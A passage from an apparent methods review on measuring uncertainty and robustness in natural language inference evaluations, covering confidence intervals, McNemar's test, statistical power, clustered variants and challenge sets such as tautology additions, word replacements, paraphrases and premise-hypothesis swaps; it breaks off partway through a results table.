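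This fails on small samples. ChatGPT's 96 percent on contradictions would get an interval that runs from 88 to 104 percent, and a perfect score would get an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty at all. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these supposed 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

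(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For the entailment items, the range is about 75 to 98 percent for ChatGPT and about 70 to 96 percent for BERT-base. These ranges are nearly the same, so the one-item difference gives no reason to think either model was better at entailment.

The ranking was different on the mismatched data, where ChatGPT scored 81.3 percent, the lowest of the five, and RoBERTa-large scored 90.7. Only the results on RTE and the matched half of MNLI therefore support a claim that ChatGPT was better at inference than all the BERT models.

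Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that more items would have been more convincing, and they repeated the RTE test on its full validation set. ChatGPT scored 88.0 percent on the 50 sampled items and 83.8 percent on the full set. Adding one worked example to the instructions appeared to lower accuracy by 8 points in the small sample but lowered it by only 0.4 on the full set. Five examples with written-out reasoning raised accuracy by 4 points in the small sample and by 6.1 on the full set. The small sample was therefore enough to detect one large effect, but it also produced an apparent effect that nearly disappeared on the full set.

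### Drawing the sample more than once

Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez drew ten random samples of 600 SNLI pairs, with 200 pairs per label in each. They tested six small language models with and without a method that supplies the relations between words in the premise and hypothesis. Gemma 2 averaged 73.6 percent without the method and 78.9 percent with it, with spreads of 1.7 and 1.6 points across the samples. The medium-sized Phi-3 averaged 87.4 and 87.8 percent, with spreads of 1.3 and 1.5 points. A single sample could easily have shown Phi-3 gaining or losing 2 points, but the results from all ten make it clear that any effect on this model was small.

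The repetition makes the uncertainty visible, though much of it was predictable. For an accuracy of 73.6 percent on 600 items, the standard error formula gives

√(0.736 × 0.264 / 600) ≈ 1.8 points

which is close to the observed 1.7. A spread much larger than the formula predicts would be a warning that the items were not independent or that something had changed between runs. The other gain is simply more data. The mean of ten independent samples has a standard error of about half a point, but so would one balanced sample of 6,000.

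Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez compared the two conditions with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. For Phi-3, the p-value was 0.54, meaning that differences at least this large would be common if the method had no effect. The test treats the two groups of scores as unrelated, so if both conditions used the same samples, it does not account for some samples being easier than others under both conditions.

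Repeated sampling also does not measure uncertainty that all the samples share. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that variation from the choice of prompt does not shrink as the number of items grows. Ten samples with one prompt give a precise estimate for that prompt, but another wording might give a different result.

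### Comparing the same items before and after an edit

An edited set has an advantage over an unrelated second sample, because each edited item has a seed item to compare it with. Suppose a model labels 300 seed items and their edited versions as follows:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 225 | 30 |
| **Original wrong** | 12 | 33 |

Its accuracy falls 6 points, from 85 to 79 percent. The drop is the net result of 30 items that went from right to wrong and 12 that went from wrong to right. The other 258 items, in the top left and bottom right, contribute nothing to it.

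McNemar's test uses only these changes. If the edit had no effect on accuracy, an item that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the expected split would be 21 and 21. With *b* items going from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 12)² / 42 ≈ 7.7

Without a real effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5 percent of samples, and 7.7 in about half a percent. The drop is therefore unlikely to be chance. Its approximate 95 percent interval is

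(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = 6 ± 4.2 points

or roughly 2 to 10 points. The edit probably did some harm, but whether the harm was slight or serious remains open.

If the researcher had treated 85 and 79 percent as scores on unrelated sets of 300 items, the margin would have been 6.1 points, and the interval would have included zero. Pairing helps because hard items tend to be hard in both versions, and subtracting one result from the other cancels out that shared difficulty. When few items change, the approximation behind the 3.84 threshold becomes unreliable. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for such comparisons, uses the approximation when at least 25 items change, with a small correction that would lower 7.7 to 6.9. Below 25, it calculates the exact probability, as for a series of coin tosses.

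McNemar's test can also compare two models on the same items. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, ChatGPT got 67 of the 75 matched MNLI items right and BERT-base got 62. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if ChatGPT got five items right that BERT-base missed, and missed none that BERT-base got right. If each of those five items were equally likely to favour either model, all five would favour the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, whichever items each model got right.

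Showing that model A is more sensitive to an edit than model B requires testing the difference between their drops. A's drop can be significant and B's not even when the two are close, such as 6 points and 5. For each seed item, the researcher can subtract A's score on the edited version from its score on the original, do the same for B, and subtract B's result from A's. The average of these values over all *n* items is the difference between the two drops, and their standard deviation divided by √*n* is its standard error.

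If a language model chooses its words partly at random, the same item can get different answers on two runs without any edit. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, as distinct from data noise, which comes from the choice of items. Running the originals twice and counting the changed answers is a simple way to check for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test, comparing two sets of answers from the same model, where the true effect is known to be zero. If 20 of 300 answers switch between right and wrong on a plain repeat, then many of the 42 changes in the example above may have nothing to do with the edit, although this would not explain why more of them went in one direction than the other.

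### How many items are enough

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. For paired right-or-wrong scores, it depends on the size of the true drop *d* and on the share *q* of items that change in either direction. Applying Miller's sample-size formula to this case gives

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*q* − *d*²) / *d*²

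for 80 percent power at the 5 percent threshold. If 14 percent of items change, as in the example, detecting a true drop of 6 points takes about 300 items. Detecting 3 points takes about 1,200. Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of items, which is why small effects are so expensive to establish. Miller reaches a similar figure with different assumptions, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 items to detect differences of 3 points.

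These figures are for the whole sample. A sample of 300 items has only 100 per label, and if the same 14 percent change, the test can reliably detect only drops of about 10 points or more within a label. A researcher who wants to know which label an edit affects should plan the sample around the number of items per label.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give an example of two models that differ by 2 points and agree on 90 percent of items. With 500 items, the power of McNemar's test is about 25 percent, so about three out of four experiments would miss the difference. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80 percent. If the models agreed on 97.5 percent of items, 500 items would be enough.

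Low power makes researchers miss real effects and overestimate the ones they detect, because a result then becomes significant only if chance has made the effect look unusually large. In Card and colleagues' example with 500 items, the significant results overstate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average, so a difference of 2 points looks like one of nearly 4. With 2,000 items, the factor is 1.1. If researchers used small challenge sets and published mainly the significant drops, the published results would therefore exaggerate how fragile the models are.

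Using the full validation set largely avoids the imprecision of small samples. Card and colleagues estimated that MNLI's matched test set, at 9,796 items, was large enough to reliably detect an improvement of 0.67 points over the best model of 2020. The matched validation set is about the same size. When edits are automatic and take little compute, there is little reason to sample only a few hundred items. Small samples make more sense when people have to write or check each edit.

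### When one seed item yields many variants

Software can easily turn one seed item into ten variants, but ten variants carry less information than ten separate items. If a model misunderstands the seed item, it will probably get most of the variants wrong as well. For *m* variants per seed item, the variance of the average score grows by what statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

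Here ρ is the correlation between the results for variants of the same seed item. If ρ is 0, the variants count as independent items, and if it is 1, all the variants of a seed item count as one item. With five variants of each of 60 seed items and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 300 variants give about as much information as 100 independent items.

Qiu measured how drawing several test items from the same template affects a score, using grade-school math problems that a program generates from templates by changing names and numbers. Across samples of 100 problems, a small language model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The ordinary 95 percent intervals were equally wide in both cases, and in the second they contained the true score only 51 percent of the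 time.

The usual remedy is to calculate uncertainty from whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, for instance, resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, to see how much the result varies. Miller uses a formula for clustered standard errors for the same purpose. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered errors were three times the ordinary ones. These corrections need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates but had only ten, the intervals contained the true score 85 percent of the time, which is much better than 51 percent, but extra seed items would have helped more than the correction.

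SNLI and MNLI examples are somewhat clustered even before editing, because workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise. A balanced sample can include all three. Drawing at most one hypothesis per premise avoids this, and with thousands of validation items, it still leaves plenty to sample from.

### Testing many edits at once

A study that tries five edits on four models performs 20 tests. If no edit had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent threshold would be

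1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

The Holm correction brings this back down to 5 percent. The researcher sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With four edits and p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the first passes because it is below 0.0125, but the second fails because it is above 0.0167. Only one edit therefore counts as having an effect, although three of the p-values are below 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, which suits exploratory work with planned follow-up studies.

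Chandrahas applied the Holm correction to a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Comparing every pair of models takes 36 tests. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were significant at the 5 percent level on their own but not after the correction. The correction should cover every test the researcher ran, including those left out of the paper. Otherwise someone could try 20 edits, publish the one with the largest drop, and present it as a single planned test.

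### What equal numbers leave unequal

Sampling equal numbers of items per label does not remove other differences between the labels. Models can still use shortcuts, because even in a sample with 100 items per label, "nobody is" will occur mostly in contradictions. A lower score on neutral items also does not prove that a model is worse at recognising neutrality, because those items may be harder or their gold labels more doubtful.

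A researcher can balance other properties too, but the groups soon become small. Dividing 300 matched MNLI items equally among three labels and five genres leaves 20 in each group. A researcher can also set limits instead of balancing groups exactly. To test how their system relates short phrases, Feng and Bikakis collected 300 pairs per label from each of four data sources. They took at most 75 of each 300 from any one type of relation, such as a conflict of colours or of postures, and at most two from any one original example. These limits stop one easy type from dominating a label, but they make the sample even less like natural data. Feng and Bikakis note that the test does not estimate how often each kind of pair occurs.

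The label mix in practical use can be very different from a third of each. In a tool that searches documents for statements that contradict each other, most pairs would have little to do with each other, so perhaps 80 percent would be neutral and 10 percent would be contradictions. Suppose the model finds 85 percent of contradictions, wrongly calls 10 percent of neutral pairs contradictions, and never makes that mistake with entailments. On a balanced set, 89 percent of the contradictions it reports would be real. In the tool, it would report 85 real contradictions and 80 false ones per 1,000 pairs, so only about half of its reports would be right.

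## Edits that should leave the label unchanged

If an edit preserves the correct label, a model should give the same answer before and after it. When the answers differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Researchers can find these errors without collecting new labels if they have good reason to believe the edit preserves the label. The reason may be logical, as when the added words are true in every situation, or it may rest on people's judgement that two sentences mean the same thing. Matching answers don't show that the model is right, because a model that always answers "entailment" also gives the same answer before and after every edit.

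### Adding a statement that is always true

To choose their edits, Naik and colleagues studied a model's mistakes. They sampled 100 errors on the matched MNLI validation data by a stacked BiLSTM, the best single model in a 2017 competition. (A BiLSTM is a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions.) In 29 of the errors the number of words shared by the two sentences seemed to have misled the model, and in 13 a negation word did. A few involved very long premises or faulty spelling and grammar. Naik and colleagues then wrote programs to make four edits to the validation items:

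- **Word overlap:** add "and true is true" to the hypothesis, so that a smaller share of its words also occurs in the premise.
- **Negation:** add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- **Length mismatch:** add "and true is true" five times to the premise.
- **Spelling error:** pick a random word in the hypothesis and either swap two neighbouring letters or replace a letter with one beside it on the keyboard.

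They call the first three distraction tests and the last a noise test.

The phrases added in the distraction tests are tautologies, statements that are true in every situation. Adding one to the premise or the hypothesis doesn't change the situations in which that sentence is true, so the correct label stays the same, whether it is entailment, neutral or contradiction.

Adding a tautology can change how people understand an English sentence, even though it adds nothing logically. Listeners usually assume that a speaker adds words for a reason, so "true is true" may sound like a hint. The tautology can also attach to the wrong part of a sentence. In "The guide says the museum is closed and false is not true", "false is not true" may be part of what the guide says. The spelling test has no logical guarantee that the label stays the same, because a typo can produce another word. For example,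 "cat" can become "car", since "t" and "r" are next to each other on the keyboard.

Two years later, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo ran three pretrained models on the same test files, so the scores are directly comparable. The table shows accuracy in percent on the matched data, combining their results from *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) with results for four of Naik and colleagues' six models.

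| Model | Unedited | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| BiLSTM that also reads characters | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| Simple BiLSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
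| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |

On the negation test, the stacked BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 74.2 to 39.5 percent, only 6 points above chance. The average loss on that test was about 23 points. The stacked BiLSTM lost more than the other five early models on all four tests, which is not surprising, since its errors had inspired the tests.

The word-overlap test can serve as a control for the negation test, because it adds a similar phrase without "not". The stacked BiLSTM lost 27.0 points on the word-overlap test and 34.7 on the negation test. RoBERTa lost 25.7 and 31.0. Most of the drop on the negation test therefore comes from adding an irrelevant statement of any kind. Naik and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their models' wrong answers, which shifted towards neutral rather than contradiction. XLNet is a partial exception, losing 18.2 and 29.2 points.

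The spelling results partly reflect how the models represent words. The stacked BiLSTM relies heavily on a stored vector for each word, which helps little when a word is misspelled. It lost 23 points, while the model that also uses characters lost 5. The bag-of-words model lost only 3, but this is not a sign of better understanding. The drop is probably small because the model adds up the vectors of all the words, so one bad vector matters little.

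The pretrained models almost passed the length test, but adding a single short tautology to the hypothesis lowered their accuracy by 18 to 26 points. The task itself may explain this difference. Most of a premise is irrelevant to the hypothesis, so a model learns to ignore extra material in it. But every part of a hypothesis normally needs support from the premise, and no MNLI premise contains the statement "true is true".

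Aspillaga and colleagues also varied how many times they added the phrase. Adding it to the premise one to five times made almost no difference to XLNet's accuracy. Adding it once to the hypothesis lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy rose with each further repetition and nearly returned to its original level. If XLNet were simply unable to process tautologies, five should have lowered accuracy at least as much as one. Repetition may make the phrase easier to recognise as noise. The drop from one phrase in one position is therefore a poor measure of how easily a model is distracted in general.

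### Language models and tautologies

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, ran a version of the negation test on large language models. They drew a balanced sample of 3,000 MNLI validation items and added one of six phrases to each hypothesis, such as "and green is not red" or "and no square is a circle". GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 54.3 percent when it answered directly. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 83.0 to 67.3 percent, about half the drop. Gemini-Pro's drop shrank from 23.1 to 7.5 points with step-by-step reasoning and no examples. One of the LLaMA 2 models had no drop, but it scored only 54 percent on the unedited items.

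Two of the six phrases are not tautologies. They are "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change". A careful reader could consider both false, and a hypothesis with a false part is false as a whole. The correct label would then be contradiction for every item with one of these phrases. Since Yuan and colleagues chose among the phrases with equal probability, this would change the correct label of about 22 percent of the items:

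2/6 (items with one of the two phrases) × 2/3 (items that were not already contradictions) ≈ 0.22

That is too few to explain the 31-point drop when GPT-4 answered without reasoning, but enough to explain the 16-point drop that remained when it used reasoning. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have come from good reasoning.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and its scores may not reflect how current models perform. Researchers still use the tests, and *ESNLIR* (2025), a Spanish inference dataset, includes translations of all four. The eight newer language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in 2026 scored between 67 and 89 percent on unedited MNLI items, no better than RoBERTa in 2020, although RoBERTa had been trained on MNLI.

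Evidence from other tasks suggests that the problem with small edits has shrunk but not disappeared. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that preserved the answers. Word-level edits such as typos and stray spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points on average, and that of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning by up to 9.3. These figures use the most harmful word-level edit on each benchmark, so a typical edit did less damage. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7.

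### Replacing a word that both sentences share

Adding "true is true" makes a sentence odd, and the oddness could itself cause errors. To make variants as natural as the originals, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, replace a word that occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis with the same new word in each. In one seed item, one sentence has a man holding up meat in a commercial kitchen and the other has a woman doing so. A variant changes "commercial" to "detached" in both sentences, and they still contradict each other.

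The variant doesn't mean the same as the seed item, but the reasoning is the same. To generate such variants, Zgreabăn and colleagues

1. find a noun, verb or adjective that both sentences contain, and hide it;
2. ask several masked language models, which are trained to fill in missing words, for 200 replacements each;
3. keep a replacement only if the model considers it at least as probable in that position as the original word, if it is the same part of speech, and if it does not already occur in either sentence;
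4. keep only the replacements that pass for both the premise and the hypothesis;
5. discard seed items with fewer than 20 variants, and draw 20 at random from the rest for each part of speech.

The probability filter removes most candidates, including variants such as one in which a crane replaces a girl. The ban on words already present protects the label. Suppose the premise is "two poodles and a boy swim" and the hypothesis is "only one boy swims". Replacing "boy" with "poodle" would turn the entailment into a contradiction. Replacing it with "dog" would do the same, and the filter would not remove that variant, though hand checks suggest that such cases are rare.

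The procedure left 2,222 seed items from SNLI's test data and 3,663 from MNLI's matched validation data. Their labels are no longer balanced. About 49 percent of the SNLI seeds are entailments, 30 percent are neutral and 20 percent are contradictions. For matched MNLI, the figures are 44, 25 and 30 percent. Requiring a shared word explains only part of the imbalance. Among SNLI items with a shared noun, 38 percent were entailments before filtering and 50 percent after, while contradictions fell from 29 to 20 percent. A replacement has to suit both sentences, which is probably harder when they describe different situations.

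The seeds and their variants have the same label mix, so accuracy on the two sets can be compared fairly, but not with accuracy on the full benchmark. The MNLI seeds were also easier than the full validation set.

MERGE leaves many shortcuts in place by design. A hypothesis-only classifier still scored 57 percent on the SNLI variants and 51 percent on the MNLI ones. A model that relies on the phrase "nobody is" can still do so, so losing that clue cannot explain a drop in accuracy. However, the new words are about three times rarer than the originals, which might make some variants slightly harder.

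Seventeen models with inference training and two language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, took the test. Their accuracy on individual variants was close to their accuracy on the seeds. Zgreabăn and colleagues then applied a stricter measure, seed-variant accuracy, which counts a seed as solved only if the model labels at least a set share of its variants correctly:

seed-variant accuracy at threshold *t* = share of seeds with at least *t* of their variants right

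As *t* rises, this accuracy can only fall or stay level. For most models, it equalled ordinary accuracy on the seeds at a threshold of around 50 percent. The highest such threshold was 58 percent, for a BERT model on matched MNLI. From a threshold of 60 percent upwards, seed-variant accuracy was significantly below seed accuracy, and it fell especially steeply for the two language models. Verbs were the hardest words to replace, followed by nouns and then adjectives. Models did no better on variants from a masked language model of their own family.

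### What a strict threshold measures

Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalise poorly. But some fall at high thresholds is inevitable for any model that makes mistakes. If a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each of 20 variants right, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only 12 percent of the time:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

With five variants per seed, the figure would be 59 percent. The score at the top threshold depends heavily on how many variants the researcher made, so it needs a baseline.

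Real errors are not independent. Models got about 97 percent of the variants right when they had labelled the seed correctly, and about 80 percent when they had not. To see why this clustering matters, consider three imaginary models that all get 90 percent of seeds and 90 percent of variants right. Model A makes its errors independently. Model B gets every variant right for 85 percent of the seeds and every variant wrong for 5 percent, and its results on the remaining 10 percent are spread evenly between all wrong and all right. Model C gets either all of a seed's variants right or none. Their seed-variant accuracies, in percent, would be roughly as follows:

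| Threshold | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 96 | 68 | 12 |
| Model B | 90 | 87 | 86 | 85 |
| Model C | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Model A keeps its seed score of 90 percent up to a threshold of about 80 percent, while model B keeps it only up to 50 percent. By that measure A is more robust, even though its results vary within most seeds and B's vary within only a tenth of them. B would still keep its score up to 50 percent if twice as many seeds had mixed results, as long as the results on those seeds were spread evenly and B's overall average stayed at 90 percent.

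A model with a matching threshold of 50 percent may therefore be slightly inconsistent or very inconsistent. The height of the curve at high thresholds is more informative, especially when compared with the curve that independent errors would produce at the same accuracy. But a good score there does not prove competence, because a model that always answers "entailment" would score 49 percent on the SNLI seeds at every threshold.

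### Paraphrases and changed answers

Paraphrasing is a more familiar way to change a sentence while keeping its meaning. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) used software to paraphrase items from the early textual entailment competitions, where each item is labeled entailed or not entailed. They discarded paraphrases too similar to the original. Crowdworkers checked the grammar and meaning of the rest, and the researchers removed 52 pairs whose label might have changed. This left 1,126 pairs with a new premise, a new hypothesis or both.

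| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.0 | 54.7 | 15.3 |
| BiLSTM | 51.6 | 51.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 72.6 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa | 83.8 | 82.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 10.1 |

BERT's accuracy rose slightly, although it changed 107 of its answers. With only two labels, each change either corrects an answer or makes it wrong, so about 56 answers must have become right and 51 wrong. Verma and colleagues therefore used the rate of changed answers as their main result. RoBERTa changed 5.5 percent of its right answers and 20.9 percent of its wrong ones, which suggests that it had nearly chosen the right label in many of the cases it got wrong. The pretrained models changed 12 to 14 percent of their answers when both sentences were new.

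Changes in individual answers also cancel out on tasks other than natural language inference. Tran (2026) used *perturber*, a software library for meaning-preserving edits, to replace words in science questions with ones that people often confuse with them. Accuracy hardly moved for any model, but around fifty of each model's answers changed.

Published rates of changed answers are hard to compare because researchers count different things. In the earlier example of 300 seed items and their edited versions, the model got 255 of the originals right. Thirty items went from right to wrong, 12 went from wrong to right, and 33 were wrong both times. Those results can yield any of these figures:

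| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | (30 − 12) / 300 | 6 points |
| Items that went from right to wrong | 30 / 300 | 10% |
| The same, as a share of the originals it got right | 30 / 255 | 12% |
| Items that changed between right and wrong | (30 + 12) / 300 | 14% |
| Items with a different answer | (42 + up to 33) / 300 | 14–25% |

The last figure is a range because, with three labels, a model can switch from one wrong answer to the other.

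In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) used the measure in the second row. They changed names or number formats in 677 grade-school maths problems, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars", and reported that the answers of three small language models changed from right to wrong on 29 to 45 percent of them. This figure is not an accuracy drop, because it leaves out the problems that went from wrong to right.

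Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, used only items that the model under test had labelled correctly. A separate language model wrote five paraphrases of each hypothesis, and the researchers kept a paraphrase only if the model under test predicted that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. If that model then labelled the two differently for the same premise, its predictions were inconsistent, even if a person would not consider the paraphrase equivalent.

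On average, at least one of the five paraphrases changed the answer for 12.9 percent of MNLI items and 16.5 percent of SNLI items. The six models had trained only on MNLI. Arakelyan and colleagues describe these figures as performance degradation, but they are not accuracy drops. The average paraphrase must have changed the answer less often than the worst of five, somewhere between 2.6 and 12.9 percent of the time on MNLI. If the five results were independent, it would be 2.7 percent:

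1 − (1 − 0.129)^(1/5) ≈ 0.027

The figures also exclude any wrong answers that a paraphrase would have corrected.

### Measuring consistency over many phrasings

Researchers can measure consistency directly when each item has several phrasings. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 problems from two tasks related to NLI. In one, the model chooses the more plausible explanation for two events. In the other, it decides whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

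They define paraphrastic consistency as the probability that a model gets two phrasings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's phrasings that the model gets right, then

consistency = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × average of [θ(1 − θ)]

Imagine a model with 80 percent accuracy. If it gets every phrasing right for 80 percent of the problems and every phrasing wrong for the rest, its consistency is 100 percent, and none of its errors depend on wording. If instead it gets four of five phrasings right for every problem, its consistency is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent. This is the lowest value possible at that accuracy *A*:

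lowest consistency = 1 − 2*A*(1 − *A*)

At 95 percent accuracy, the lowest value is 90.5 percent. A highly accurate model can therefore have a high consistency score even if all its errors depend on phrasing. To allow for this, Srikanth and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from phrasing:

share due to phrasing = average of [θ(1 − θ)] / [*A*(1 − *A*)]

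On the problems derived from SNLI, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 84.6 percent and a consistency of 90.1 percent, after a correction for how the problems were chosen. By this formula, phrasing accounted for about 38 percent of the variation, and differences in how hard the problems were for the model accounted for the rest. Romanou and colleagues used the same decomposition and found that phrasing accounted for up to half of the variation in newer language models. They ran each prompt once, so their figures may include some random variation between runs.

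On three of the four sets of problems, RoBERTa was more consistent across machine-written paraphrases than across human-written ones. The human writers had seen the whole problem and changed the wording more. Tests that use only machine paraphrases, such as those by Verma et al. and Arakelyan et al., may therefore underestimate how much wording affects a model's predictions.

Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy. A bag-of-words model choosing between two explanations was 100 percent consistent but only 52.4 percent accurate, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

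## Edits that should change the label

Label-changing edits can expose a model that keeps its old answer when the meaning has changed. Label-preserving edits, which can catch a model that changes its answer for no good reason, cannot catch this fault, and a model that has it would even look consistent on them.

Edits that should change the label are harder to make than edits that should preserve it, which a researcher can apply to every item without looking at its label. The researcher has to work out the new label, which can depend on the old one. For example, negating a hypothesis turns an entailment into a contradiction but leaves a neutral item neutral, because a hypothesis that may be true given the premise may also be false.

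### Swapping two related words

Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, start from pairs of words whose relation they know. They tested ESIM, the Decomposable Attention Model and a simpler network called a conditional encoder, all trained on SNLI. Their procedure is to

1. take a list of word pairs that are either antonyms (opposites) or a general term and a more specific one;
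2. find SNLI items with one word of a pair in the premise and the other in the hypothesis;
3. swap the two words;
4. label the new items by hand and discard any that make no sense. (Contradictions that rest on antonyms keep their label, because being opposites works in both directions.)

In one item, the premise is "A little girl hugs her brother on a footbridge in a forest" and the hypothesis is "A pair of siblings are on a bridge". This is an entailment, since every footbridge is a bridge. Swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" makes the label neutral, because the bridge in the premise might be one for cars. The two versions contain the same words, so a model can only distinguish them by which sentence has the more specific term.

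The table shows accuracy in percent for swaps of general and specific terms. About 42 percent of the swapped items have a new gold label. The last column is calculated from the others and is not in the paper. For ESIM, it is (64.8 − 0.42 × 31.5) / 0.58 ≈ 89.

| Model | Before the swap | After the swap | After, label changed | After, label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 89.8 | 64.8 | 31.5 | 89 |
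| Decomposable Attention Model | 81.9 | 69.1 | 50.9 | 82 |
| Conditional encoder | 82.8 | 54.3 | 27.1 | 74 |

All three drops are significant by McNemar's test. For ESIM and the Decomposable Attention Model, almost the whole drop comes from items whose label changed, so the swap itself did not confuse these models.

### Insensitivity, polarity and unseen pairs

Sanchez Carmona and colleagues look for three causes of such errors. One is insensitivity, a model's tendency to give an edited item the same answer as the original because the two look alike. They measured it most directly in a related test that replaced one word of an antonym pair with a word close in meaning to the other. The premise "An elderly woman sitting on a bench" contradicts "A young mother sits down", but is neutral towards "An aged mother sits down". Of 294 items whose label changed in this way, ESIM got 131 wrong, repeating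 its earlier answer in 100 of them.

A word pair's polarity is the label it most often appears with in the training data. "Sunset" in the premise with "sunrise" in the hypothesis mostly occurs in contradictions, so a model can learn to answer contradiction whenever it sees that pair. A pair is unseen if it never occurs in a particular order in the training data. A model may have seen "sunset" followed by "sunrise" but never the reverse, though the order would not matter to someone who knew that the words were opposites.

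Swapping antonyms had little effect on accuracy. The Decomposable Attention Model scored 94.6 percent before and after the swap, and ESIM fell from 97.0 to 93.3. But every item in this test is a contradiction and remains one, so a model that is insensitive to the swap keeps its correct answers. Polarity also helps the models. Only 11 percent of the swapped pairs have a polarity other than contradiction, so a model that relied on polarity alone could score 89 percent. On the 40 items with an unseen pair, where polarity gives no help, the Decomposable Attention Model got only 20 right, compared with 567 of the other 580. Unseen pairs of general and specific terms caused no such trouble. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that the models' word vectors already record which words are more general.

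Unlike most challenge sets built from SNLI, these start from training items. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues wanted each edited item to contain only words and sentence structures that had appeared in the models' training data, so that unfamiliar language could not explain an error. The drawback is that a model may partly memorize the label of the training item and repeat it for the near-copy. One of their experiments suggests this. They used one sentence of an item as both premise and hypothesis, changing only the word pair, and then swapped the two words. These items look less like the training data, and on those whose label changed, ESIM scored 55.1 percent, compared with 31.5 for the near-copies, and the Decomposable Attention Model scored 78.3, compared with 50.9. Starting from validation items would have shown whether the errors came from memorization or from a more general insensitivity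 to the edits.

### Swapping the premise and the hypothesis

Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, exchange the whole sentences. What should happen then depends on the label. If the premise *P* rules out the hypothesis *H*, then *H* also rules out *P*:

(*P* → not *H*) is equivalent to (*H* → not *P*)

Swapping the premise and hypothesis should leave a contradiction unchanged. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts "Two dogs are running through a field", whichever comes first. Entailment usually holds in only one direction. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the animals outdoors could be horses. The swap should therefore change most entailments to neutral, except where the two sentences mean the same thing.

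Wang and colleagues scored the models on the swapped items against the old labels, without relabeling them, so low accuracy on entailments can be a good sign. The table gives accuracy in percent on test data before and after the swap.

| Model | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
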